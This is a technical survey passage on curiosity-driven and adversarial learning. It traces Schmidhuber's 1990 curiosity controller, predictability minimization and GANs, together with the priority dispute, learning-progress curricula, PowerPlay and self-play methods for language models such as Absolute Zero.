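Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, a paper for the 1990 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), describes a controller with special inputs for pain and pleasure. A second network, the model, learns to predict all of the controller's next inputs. The controller uses the model to estimate how a small change in its actions would affect the pain that follows, and adjusts its weights accordingly.

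The two networks can deadlock. If the model is wrong, the controller may keep repeating the action that looks best, so the model never gets data on the alternatives that would correct it. One remedy in the paper is to make the controller's actions partly random and to learn how much randomness to use. Another is curiosity, which gives the controller extra reward whenever the model's predictions are wrong.

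Let x be the controller's action, h the history before it, y the observation that follows and M(h, x) the model's prediction. Both networks then care about the same quantity:

J = E[Σ ‖y − M(h, x)‖²]

The sum runs over time steps. The model adjusts its weights to make J smaller, while the controller looks for actions that make it larger. If curiosity is the controller's only reward, the game is zero-sum, since one network's gain is the other's loss. If the controller also responds to pain and pleasure, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the model neither gains nor loses when the controller avoids pain.

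How the game ends depends on the environment. If every outcome is predictable and the model learns them all, J falls to zero and the controller has nothing left to gain. But if the controller can also toss a fair coin, then once the model has learned everything else, the controller can do no better than to keep tossing the coin forever. The noisy-TV problem is therefore the solution of this game, and better learning algorithms would only reach it sooner. Rewarding the model's improvement, as Schmidhuber did from 1991, removes the conflict between the two, because the controller then gains when the model learns.

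### Codes that resist prediction

Schmidhuber's second adversarial method, predictability minimization, dates from 1991 and 1992. An encoder network turns each input into a code made of several numbers, or units. For each unit, a predictor tries to guess its value from the other units. With cᵢ for unit i and Pᵢ for the prediction of it, the contested quantity is

J = E[Σ (cᵢ − Pᵢ)²]

where the sum runs over the units. The predictors try to make J smaller and the encoder tries to make it larger.

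The best possible predictor outputs a unit's average value given the values of the other units. Its mean squared error equals the variance of the unit minus the variance of the prediction. A unit can therefore raise J by varying more from one input to the next, or by becoming less predictable from the other units.

Suppose the inputs are pictures of a shape that is equally likely to be a circle or a square and, independently, black or white. The code has two units, each between 0 and 1. If both units encode the color, each can be predicted perfectly from the other, and J is zero. J is also zero if both units are always 1. If one encodes the color and the other the shape, each predictor can do no better than to predict 0.5, and J is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the highest possible value. This code distinguishes all four pictures with two independent binary digits, so it contains no redundancy.

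The contest alone produces a good code here, but it doesn't always make the units independent. When units can take intermediate values, one unit might affect another's variance without changing its mean. That kind of dependence doesn't help a predictor trained to minimize squared error.

### The game of 2014

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train a generator G and a discriminator D. The generator turns random numbers z into samples, such as images. The discriminator receives some real samples from a dataset and some generated ones, and outputs the probability D(x) that a sample x is real. To match the other two games, their objective can be written with its sign reversed and logarithms to base 2:

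J = −E[log₂ D(x)] − E[log₂(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real samples and the second over random inputs to the generator. J is a code length, the average number of bits the discriminator needs to encode two labels, one for a real sample and one for a generated sample. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce J and the generator to increase it.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

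D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

where p_data and p_G are the probabilities of x among real and generated samples. Suppose the dataset contains pictures A and B in equal proportion. A generator that produces only some third picture is easy to catch, and J is zero. If it produces only A, the discriminator gives A a one-in-three chance of being real and is certain about B, so J is about 1.38 bits. If the generator produces A and B equally often, the discriminator can only say 50% every time. Each label then costs one bit and J reaches its maximum of 2.

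Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Against the best discriminator, J equals 2 minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap. The generator's best strategy is therefore to reproduce the data distribution exactly.

The proof assumes that the players can use any functions. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to actual networks, whose weights may get stuck short of the solution. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists this as a limitation of the theory. In practice, training the generator too far ahead of the discriminator may also cause the generator to produce the same few samples over and over.

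Goodfellow and colleagues also recommend changing the generator's objective, which makes the game no longer zero-sum. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated image a 1% chance of being real. Raising that to 2% increases J by only about 0.015 bits, so a poor generator gets little guidance. They suggest that the generator instead maximize log D(G(z)), which rises by one bit for the same change. The equilibrium stays the same. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow's guide to the subject, explains that the minimax version is interesting mostly because it is easy to analyze.

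### How closely the games match

| | Adversarial curiosity | Predictability minimization | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to increase J | Controller | Encoder | Generator |
| Tries to reduce J | World model | Predictors | Discriminator |
| What the second player predicts | Next observation | Each unit of the code | Whether a sample is real |
| Where the data come from | Results of the controller's actions | Inputs to the encoder | A dataset and the generator |
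| What training is for | A better world model | A code with independent units | Realistic samples |

Schmidhuber (2019) obtains a GAN by restricting the curiosity game to one-step trials in which the controller observes nothing. The controller outputs a sample x. The environment returns 1 if x belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise, and the world model predicts this value.

The one-step trials are unobjectionable because, although the 1990 controller was a recurrent network built to act continuously, a sequence can have length one. The 1990 design also allowed the controller's outputs to be random, with a learned mean and spread. A GAN feeds its random numbers into the generator as input, so it can produce much more complicated distributions, but this difference in the network doesn't change the game.

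The environment is harder to match, because Goodfellow and colleagues label a sample by its source, whereas Schmidhuber's environment checks whether the sample belongs to a set. If the set contains A and B, a generator that always produces A always gets the answer 1. The world model soon learns this, and the generator earns nothing. It would also earn nothing by producing A and B equally often, so it has no incentive to match the data. In a GAN, A is labeled real when it comes from the dataset and generated when it comes from the generator. How predictable the label is depends on how often the generator produces A, which pushes the generator toward the proportions in the data. The right probability for x therefore changes as the generator learns, so the discriminator is not predicting a fixed environment's response to x.

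Labelling images by membership in the training set usually gives the same result as labelling them by source, because a generated photograph will almost never match a training photograph pixel for pixel. But then the environment always returns 0 for the generator's outputs. A world model trained only on those outputs would learn to predict 0 every time, and the generator could no longer increase its error. The discriminator's predictions remain uncertain only because it is also trained on real samples, which the generator did not produce. In the version of the 1990 design where both networks learn together, the model learns from what happens as the controller acts. The curiosity principle allows the model to be trained on additional data, but the GAN depends on it.

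The two games also have different purposes. The 1990 controller creates surprises to improve the world model. In a GAN, the discriminator's mistakes are useful because they improve the generator, and a user who only wants images can discard the discriminator after training. A GAN has succeeded when the discriminator can do no better than chance, as in predicting a fair coin toss. A curious agent should avoid such situations.

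A GAN is an instance of the 1990 game if that game is defined broadly, as one network producing outputs and another predicting something about them, with opposite objectives. Schmidhuber's narrower construction, in which a fixed environment checks whether an output belongs to a set, doesn't reproduce the 2014 theorem. A GAN learns the distribution of its data because it also has real samples and labels marking each sample as real or generated. Requiring the game to be zero-sum would also exclude GANs trained with the modified generator objective.

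### The argument over credit

The dispute began before the GAN paper was published, and it first concerned predictability minimization (PM). In the reviews on NIPS's page for *Generative Adversarial Nets*, an anonymous reviewer asked how the submission was related to PM. The reviewer noted that PM turns structured data into independent random outputs, while the new method turns independent random inputs into structured data, and asked whether "inverse PM" might be a better name.

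In their reply, Goodfellow and colleagues said that the two networks in the older method had separate objectives designed to make them compete, whereas a GAN has a single value function. They added that nearly all engineering involves competition between forces of some kind. They also expected to fit the citations the reviewer had requested into the final version.

The published paper calls predictability minimization the most relevant earlier work on competing networks and lists three differences:

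1. In a GAN, competition is the only training criterion. In predictability minimization, it is an addition that encourages units to be independent while the network does some other task.
2. In predictability minimization, the networks compete over the value of a single number. In a GAN, one network produces a whole image or other large output, which becomes the other network's input.
3. Predictability minimization is an optimization problem with a function to be minimized, while a GAN is a minimax game.

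Schmidhuber rejects the third point, and the mathematics supports him, because the method is a minimax game if the encoder maximizes the same J that the predictors minimize. The first point is true of versions that add another task, but the example of the shapes and colors shows that competition alone can be enough. The second difference is real, because the predictors never evaluate whether a picture is realistic and the encoder doesn't generate pictures.

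On December 4, 2016, Goodfellow gave a tutorial at NIPS in Barcelona with slides titled *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*. Schmidhuber raised predictability minimization from the audience, and Goodfellow declined to debate it there. In his 2019 paper, published in a journal in 2020, Schmidhuber put artificial curiosity at the center of his case and treated predictability minimization as a close relative of GANs.

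In November 2024, NeurIPS (2024) gave the GAN paper a Test of Time award, which honors influential papers from the conference ten years earlier. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* that they had made an exception and honored two papers because both had undeniable influence. Andrew Ng, who had taught Goodfellow, welcomed the news in his letter *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*. Because the award is for influence and only papers from the 2014 conference were eligible, it doesn't settle who had the idea first.

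Schmidhuber has continued to press his claim. He told Jazzyear that he already had what people now call a GAN in 1990, and that the field is full of "inadvertent or deliberate plagiarism". The European Commission's short biography, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, credits him with introducing the principles of GANs in 1990 and 1991. In September 2026, his *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* again traced his work on artificial curiosity to 1990.

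In 2026, a related argument began over world models. According to *The Eighty-Year Argument*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that neither he nor Schmidhuber had invented them, and that making an idea work matters more than having it. By that standard, the 1990 NIPS paper has a weak claim to GANs, because its experiments test memory and pole balancing, not curiosity. The 2014 paper presents generated digits, faces and small photographs, although one reviewer found the work "quite preliminary".

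### What the documents establish

The evidence for Schmidhuber's priority is strong. The 1990 paper states the curiosity principle and cites a technical report from the same year. The fuller account, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991), appeared in a conference volume. *Five Months in Munich*, a commentary by akmaier, dates the report to February and November 1990 and the volume to August 1991. Schmidhuber had therefore published a design in which one network is rewarded for another's errors more than 20 years before the GAN paper, though an even earlier example may exist. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim to be the first to make networks compete and acknowledged that others had used the general idea.

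The description of the 1990 design as a zero-sum game came later. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), Schmidhuber used the term only for his 1997 betting game. But he also wrote there that the 1990 rewards were proportional to the predictor's errors, and he repeated this in his 2010 survey. Opposite objectives follow directly from that rule, so he did not invent the underlying reading in response to GANs.

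Goodfellow may not have been the first to describe a GAN in the narrower sense either. Schmidhuber dates GANs to 2010, when Olli Niemitalo proposed in a blog post that one network could fill in missing data while another tried to tell the results from real examples. That proposal is much closer to the 2014 design than the curious controller is, because it includes both real examples and the task of telling them from generated ones.

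There is much less evidence that GANs descended from any of this work. In the interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), Goodfellow accepted that the idea originated during an evening out in Montreal on May 26, 2014, about two weeks before the NIPS deadline. The reviews show that he and his colleagues knew about predictability minimization by the time they answered the reviewers, but not whether they knew about it that evening. Neither the reviews nor the reply mentions the 1990 curiosity work.

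In the GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues name a different related method, noise-contrastive estimation, in which a model learns by distinguishing data from artificial noise. If a previously trained model generates the noise, the method can be used to train a series of increasingly better models. They describe this as an informal competition, similar in spirit to the one in GANs. The documents are consistent with independent rediscovery. They can't exclude indirect influence through colleagues or other papers, but none shows that Goodfellow took the idea from Schmidhuber.

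## The case for tracking progress on goals

Schmidhuber's agent measures how much better it has become at compressing everything it has ever observed. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan work in developmental robotics, which tries to build robots that acquire skills in stages, as infants do. A robot might practice gripping, walking and following a face on the same day, and they wanted it to spend its time on whichever of these it was currently improving at. They therefore measure improvement separately for each kind of experience, or for each goal, rather than over the robot's whole history.

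### Comparing like with like

Comparing a robot's recent average prediction error with its average a little earlier fails as a way to reward progress once the robot can do more than one thing, as Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) explain in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. Suppose the robot's error is 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.2 when it tracks a moving light. Switching from gripping to tracking cuts the error by 0.6 although the robot has learned nothing, while practice at gripping might cut it by 0.05, so the robot will seek out such switches.

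Schmidhuber's formula avoids this mistake by scoring the old and new compressors on the same data, but the agent must then keep rechecking its record. Oudeyer and colleagues instead compare errors only between similar situations. They credit Schmidhuber with an earlier version for a grid world, where two situations counted as similar only if they were identical. A real robot never meets the same situation twice, so it has to work out for itself which situations are similar.

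Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), works as follows:

1. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers: its sensor readings, its action and the readings that followed.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds too many (250, say), the algorithm cuts it in two along one of the sensor or action values, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as alike as possible.
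3. Each region has its own predictor and its own record of squared errors.
4. Progress in a region is the fall in its average error. The average typically covers about 25 predictions, and the robot compares it with the same average 15 predictions earlier.
5. The robot lists some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region shows the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead.

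IAC keeps the whole history, as Schmidhuber recommends, but uses only one region at a time. Oudeyer and colleagues estimate that 3 million experiences, or about 34 days of activity, would fit in 230 megabytes, and that the robot could still make a prediction within a few milliseconds.

They first tried it on a simulated wheeled robot in a room with a toy that reacted to sound. One range of pitches made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. A third made it stop, so that its distance depended on how the robot moved. After about 250 steps the robot concentrated on making the toy jump. Later it moved on to making the toy stop, and rarely used the random range.

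A robot that acted at random learned the third range faster at first, because it spent a third of its time there while the curious robot was still working on the easy one. But over 100 runs, the curious robot reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times sooner.

### The robot on the play mat

The better-known test used a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, or crouch and bite. Its sensors registered whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. One toy was suitable for biting and another for bashing, but the robot had no information about which was which.

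In a typical run, it began with random actions and then spent a while looking around. Next it bit in all directions, and after that it bashed without looking at anything in particular. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys. It then started biting the toy it could bite, and finally bashing the one it could bash.

Each run took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. In 34% of runs, looking came first, and unaimed attempts came before aimed ones for both biting and bashing. Every run included a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% included a period of frequent successful bashing. According to *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a robot that shared its mat with an "adult" robot also discovered that it could interact with the other robot by voice.

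The designers did not program the order of these stages, but their choices strongly influenced it. Looking has two settings to learn, biting three and bashing four, so the robot went from the simplest movement to the most complicated. The toys had visual tags that were easy to detect. They also came to rest before each new action, so the robot never had to plan ahead. The experiment shows that falling error can produce an orderly sequence of skills, but psychological research is needed to establish whether infants or adults follow the same signal.

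### From predicting to achieving

IAC rewards better predictions, and a robot can become very good at predicting that its bites will miss. Later work therefore often rewards competence progress, which is improvement at achieving goals. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, write it as

LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) − P_t(g)

where P_t(g) is the agent's probability of achieving goal g after t training episodes, and k is the number of further episodes. A juggler who goes from one catch in ten to four in ten has made progress of 0.3, even if they can't predict the balls' flight any better than before. Gaven and colleagues note that this approach has let physical robots learn to use tools within a few dozen hours.

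Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that learning progress can be measured on any objective, so its value depends on the chosen objective. Compression progress leaves less to the designer, because its objective is always a shorter description of the data, but it doesn't reward the agent for being able to do things.

An agent can't observe its future improvement, so in practice it uses its recent improvement, P_t(g) − P_{t−k}(g), as a forecast. This causes trouble when the agent forgets. Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones. If success at some goal drops from 90% to 60%, its progress is −0.3, and the agent will avoid the goal just when it needs practice. Absolute learning progress ignores the sign:

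ALP(g) = |P_t(g) − P_{t−k}(g)|

The neglected goal now scores 0.3, so the agent returns to it. Forgetting raises the score under this rule, so an agent that can partly control its own forgetting might exploit the rule.

### Choosing what a network studies next

The same idea can set a curriculum for a network that has no body and takes no actions. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) treats the choice of training task as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines whose payouts keep changing. Each machine is a task, and its payout is the amount the network learns from one batch of examples, divided by the time the batch takes to process. The algorithm is more likely to choose tasks with high recent payouts, but it picks a task at random 5% of the time.

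There are many ways to measure "the amount the network learns". In one test, a network had to copy a sequence of random bits a given number of times. The test had 169 versions, and the aim was to master the hardest. The table compares using several signals to choose versions with choosing them at random.

| Signal | What it measures | Speed on the copying task |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain | Fall in error on the batch just studied | Somewhat faster |
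| Self-prediction gain | Fall in error on a fresh batch from the same task | Somewhat faster |
| Target prediction gain | Fall in error on the hardest task | Somewhat faster |
| Gradient prediction gain | Squared size of the error's gradient | Much slower |
| Gradient variational complexity gain | Estimated growth in the information stored in the weights | About twice as fast |
| L2 gain | Growth in the squared size of the weights | Much slower |

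A network that trained only on the hardest version learned nothing.

Prediction gain is biased toward noisy tasks. A network usually gets better at the batch it has just trained on, even if it learned only quirks of that batch. Graves and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, expected prediction gain equals true progress plus the variance of the gradient, so if two tasks offer equal progress, the noisier one scores higher. Testing on a fresh batch removes the bias but makes each measurement less reliable.

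The complexity signals come from the minimum description length principle, which minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), but they reward an increase in L(H), the description length of the model. Graves and colleagues argue that a network trained to keep the total small should store more information in its weights only when this shortens the description of the data by even more. Compression progress would measure that saving directly.

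On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, prediction gain led to faster learning and more completed tasks than choosing tasks at random, but most of the other signals were no better than random. Graves and colleagues call random choice "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suspect it does well because the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its training even when tasks are chosen at random. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, also from 2017, reported that an automatic curriculum did about as well as a handmade one on a five-step navigation task in the game Minecraft.

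### Fetching items in Minecraft

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) tried the approach on a much larger problem in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*. They gave their agent five minutes to obtain a requested Minecraft item. There were 107 possible items, from dirt to diamond tools, and many required obtaining others first. They counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time.

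When items were requested at random, the agent learned 17. A bonus for picking up any item, requested or not, raised the total to 43, and restricting the bonus to items the agent could not yet obtain reliably raised it to about 70. Choosing which items to request by absolute progress then raised it to 82, so the two bonuses added far more items than the progress signal did. Each setting had only one run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

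When the signal counted only improvement, the agent reached 79 items but kept losing and relearning many of them. For example, if it got slightly better at finding saplings, the curriculum assigned them more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface. It then improved at other surface items, which the curriculum also assigned more often, and it forgot how to mine. Measuring absolute progress broke this cycle because it detected the decline in mining immediately.

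Measuring progress also means choosing how far back to look. Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time, and each measurement uses 200 attempts. The standard error of the difference between two measurements is then 5 percentage points, so a real improvement of 3 points could easily go undetected. Waiting longer lets the improvement add up, but the result then describes an earlier version of the agent. Kanitscheider and colleagues measured progress as the difference between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of success, with extra weight for items that the agent rarely obtained.

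### Why not just pick tasks of medium difficulty?

A simpler rule is to practice whatever the agent gets right about half the time. It requires only the current success rate. It also suits training methods that compare several attempts at one problem, since the agent learns nothing from these comparisons when all the attempts succeed or all fail.

But a middling success rate can have causes that practice won't change. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of jungle planks, which an agent can collect only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, even a perfect agent will succeed only 20% of the time. Once the agent reaches that rate, its progress is zero, and a progress-based curriculum moves on to other goals.

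Some curricula for language models follow the medium-difficulty rule while aiming at learning gains. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *DUMP* (2025) both use a bandit that favors groups of problems with a large average absolute advantage. An answer's advantage is its reward relative to the other answers to the same problem. If answers are simply right or wrong, and the method scales rewards by their spread, the expected absolute advantage is

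2√(p(1 − p))

where p is the success rate. This is highest, at 1, when p is 50%. A problem like the jungle planks, with p stuck at 20%, would still score 0.8. The success rate indicates whether the attempts differ enough to learn from, but not whether the learner is improving.

### An agent that estimates its own progress

Tracking progress goal by goal becomes impractical when there are thousands of goals. Gaven and colleagues used a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where an agent can pick things up, grow plants with water, and raise animals by feeding them. They gave the agent 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal. Eighty percent of the goals were impossible because something necessary was missing, and only 0.1% involved raising a carnivore, the hardest task.

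Their system, MAGELLAN, trains a language model to read a goal and estimate the agent's chance of achieving it. It also keeps earlier versions of this estimator and measures a goal's learning progress as the absolute difference between the old and new estimates. The agent practices goals in proportion to their learning progress, with some chosen at random. Because the model treats similar goals alike, success at growing one plant also changes its estimates for other plants.

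MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made goal categories that reached 90% success on every type of possible goal. On goals it had never practiced, its estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and so had to assume zero for new ones. Its error was larger for carnivore goals, at 0.30.

A method with human-made goal categories learned even faster. One category contained all the impossible goals, so the method could rule them out together, while MAGELLAN kept picking them when it chose goals at random. Gaven and colleagues used a small language model with 248 million parameters and advise against generalizing the results to real-world settings.

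### Choosing problems for language models

Most curricula for training language models are still based on difficulty. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes most current methods this way, and the easy-to-hard schedules in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* rank problems by success rate or the complexity of the reasoning. One exception is *Ladders of Thought* (2026), which uses a bandit that favors the difficulty level where accuracy has recently risen most.

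*Actor-Curator* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement on individual problems. A small second model, the curator, selects problems for the main model. After each update, the system checks how the probabilities of the main model's answers have changed. Suppose half of its answers to a problem were right, and the update makes each right answer 20% more likely and each wrong one 20% less likely. The estimated success rate rises from 50% to 60%, and the curator receives a reward proportional to this gain. But the system checks the same answers the model has just trained on, so the measure may share prediction gain's bias toward noise.

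Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and recorded its best test score, in percent, within 100 training steps. The second and third methods in the table both favor problems that the model solves about 50% of the time.

| Test | Random choice | Absolute advantage | Predicted success near 50% | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
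| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Choosing by measured improvement did better than random choice on four of the five tests, most clearly on ARC-1D, but worse on MATH500. The lead on AIME was two problems out of 30. The curator added about 9% to the training time.

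### Stepping stones

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that it is best to practice the task with the most expected progress if three conditions hold: all tasks matter equally, practicing one doesn't immediately affect performance at the others, and practicing one doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. The last two rarely hold, and a good curriculum depends on their failing, because the reason to practice easy tasks is that they help with hard ones. Recent progress also can't be used to tell a task that is just within reach from a hopeless one if the agent has never succeeded at either.

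Pappalardo and colleagues tested this in Craftax, a survival game, with 256 goals. When all goals counted equally, choosing goals by absolute learning progress beat choosing them at random or by medium difficulty. They also asked a language model, before training, which goals were likely to help with which others and what the agent should master before trying each one. Combining these judgments with absolute progress made little difference to an ordinary agent's final results, but it raised average success from 25.5% to 31.3% for an agent that could reuse its behavior from one goal while pursuing another.

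The language model's judgments mattered more when only one goal counted. With progress alone, the agent's final success rate was 0% for placing a furnace and 2% for reaching the dungeon. Adding the judgments raised these rates to 79% and 44%. For the goal of holding 64 pieces of wood, the judgments led the agent to practice collecting smaller amounts first, and its final success rate averaged 17%. Progress alone gave it no reason to prefer those smaller amounts, because it had not yet made progress on the one goal that counted.

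## PowerPlay and agents that invent their own problems

In most of these curricula, someone had to supply the goals or problems that the agent chose from. But a teacher usually doesn't know which tasks the learner can't yet do, as *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) points out. In *POWERPLAY* (2011), Schmidhuber describes an algorithm that makes up its own tasks.

### Searching for a task and its solution together

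PowerPlay keeps a solver, which can be a program or a neural network, and a list of the tasks the solver has learned. It then repeats four steps:

1. Generate a candidate, which is a program that defines a new task and changes a copy of the solver.
2. Check that the old solver fails at the new task and the changed solver succeeds.
3. Check that the changed solver can still do every task on the list.
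4. If the candidate passes, keep the changed solver and add the task to the list. Otherwise, try another candidate.

The search tries candidates roughly in order of 2ᴸ × k, where L is the candidate's length in bits and k is the number of steps it takes to run, including all the checks. One more bit therefore counts as much as a doubling of the time, as in Schmidhuber's second measure of compression. Searching for a task and a solution together need not be harder than searching for a solution alone, because the algorithm can choose a task that happens to have an easy solution.

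A task specifies the right answer, a time limit and a maximum length for the solver in bits. If the solver can do an old task in 100 steps, doing it in 50 is a new task, because the old solver fails at it. Doing the old tasks with a shorter solver is also a new task. This links PowerPlay to compression progress, although it compresses the solver's skills rather than everything the agent has observed. Schmidhuber adds that one could also store the whole history and allow compressing it further as a task. The test is also pass or fail, so saving 10,000 bits counts no more than saving 10, provided both exceed a set minimum.

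Suppose a solver receives a number and must answer with another. It has 50 bits of storage and answers 0 unless it has a rule for that number. Storing one answer takes 20 bits, and the rule "multiply the number by itself" takes 25.

| Step | New task | Why the old solver fails | Change to the solver | Storage used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Given 3, answer 9 | It answers 0 | Store the answer | 20 bits |
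| 2 | Given 4, answer 16 | It answers 0 | Store the answer | 40 bits |
| 3 | Do both tasks in under 30 bits | It needs 40 | Replace both answers with the squaring rule | 25 bits |

The squaring rule would have worked at step 1, but it is 5 bits longer than a stored answer and so takes about 32 times as much computation to find. By step 3, there is no room for another stored answer, so the search has to continue until it finds something else. Once the solver has the squaring rule, "given 5, answer 25" no longer counts as a new task, because the solver can already do it. "Given 5, answer 7" does count, and there is room for it, so PowerPlay accepts an arbitrary exception as readily as a general rule.

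### The first experiments

*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes two small versions. In one, a network labeled each point in a square as 0 or 1, and every new task was to change the label of some point. About half of the search time went on simplifying the network. The boundary between the labels started as a straight line and became more curved as the network used up the simple tasks.

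In the other experiment, a recurrent network with 1,120 connections moved a small window around a photograph of the city of Lugano. In 8 hours on an ordinary PC, it learned 340 tasks. Of these, 67 were new sequences of movements, up to 27 steps long. The other 273 made the network simpler or reduced its use of connections. The search changed between 1 and 15 weights at a time, but the changes that produced new skills averaged only 2.9 weights. A typical task used about 600 connections, so each new skill relied almost entirely on existing weights.

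These skills had no purpose outside the network. Each task required the network to stop in a particular internal state when given a few input numbers, and that state was whichever one it had reached when it first learned to stop on those inputs. Srivastava and colleagues gave the network no outside tasks, so the experiments don't show that inventing problems helps an agent solve useful ones. Schmidhuber expects it often will, but he concedes that one can design outside tasks for which the self-invented ones slow the search down.

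### Old skills and trivial tasks

If PowerPlay rechecks every old task, accepting the first thousand tasks takes about 500,000 checks, not counting those on failed candidates. To reduce this number, Schmidhuber proposes recording which parts of the solver each task uses and rechecking only the tasks that a change could affect. Since the time spent on a candidate includes checking, the search then favors changes that leave most old skills unaffected. This works less well for parts that many skills share. In the Lugano network, every new skill used about 110 of the same connections, so changing one of them meant rechecking all of those skills.

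In a changing world, the agent can't repeat an old task exactly, so PowerPlay replays the recorded inputs and checks that the solver still produces the same actions. A solver that has found a better way to act would fail this check. Schmidhuber also describes looser versions that allow some forgetting if average performance improves.

The easiest way to avoid rechecking earlier tasks is to store each new solution in an unused part of the solver. With unlimited storage, PowerPlay could do this forever and learn only a list of unrelated answers. Schmidhuber replies that real solvers run out of room, and that reusing old code often takes less computation than finding new code. He also suggests requiring a minimum improvement, to prevent an endless series of tiny ones. In the Lugano experiment, the minimum was a 0.1% reduction in the sum of the squared weights.

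These measures limit the number of trivial tasks but don't make the remaining ones worthwhile. PowerPlay is also greedy. It takes the acceptable task that needs the least computation, without considering what that task might lead to, so many easy tasks can delay a hard but important one. An ideal agent maximizing compression progress would plan ahead, but it would need far more computation. Schmidhuber still considered PowerPlay practical enough to use in *One Big Net For Everything* (2018), which proposes a single network that would keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones.

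### Experiments with yes-or-no answers

*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (2022) returns to rewarding the agent for what it learns. The controller designs an experiment by generating the weights of a small network, which runs and then outputs yes or no. The reward is the information gain from the answer, which can't exceed one bit on average.

In a simulated control task, these experiments helped the agent find states with extrinsic reward. Over time, its model could already predict the results of short experiments, so the controller had to design longer ones despite their larger penalty. In a second test, the experiments were pure computations with no environment, and the reward from new ones fell over time. Both tests were small, and the paper warns that generating weights directly may not work well for large networks.

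### Language models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea, which they trace back to Schmidhuber, to language models in *Absolute Zero*. A single model alternates between two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The computer can check every answer, so nobody has to supply solutions.

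The solver gets a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 otherwise

The reward is 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times. The formula measures only difficulty, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for expected improvement. Unlike PowerPlay's basic version, the method does not guarantee that the solver keeps its old skills.

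They began with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on human text and code. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Self-play raised the model's average on coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%, and on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%. The combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Several models trained on human-written mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, averaging up to 45.8%.

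The proposer's reward contributed little to these gains. In a test with a related model, self-play raised the combined average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward, the average still reached 45.4%. Showing the proposer a changing selection of earlier problems and requiring it to write something different mattered more. Without those examples, the average was 43.8%.

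### What happens when the proposer chases difficulty

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, aiming to prove 3,323 theorems in the formal language Lean. For each unsolved theorem, a proposer wrote a simpler related one for the solver to practice on. When the reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the proposer drifted toward long, convoluted statements. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B". These theorems were hard enough to earn reward but did not help the solver with the original ones.

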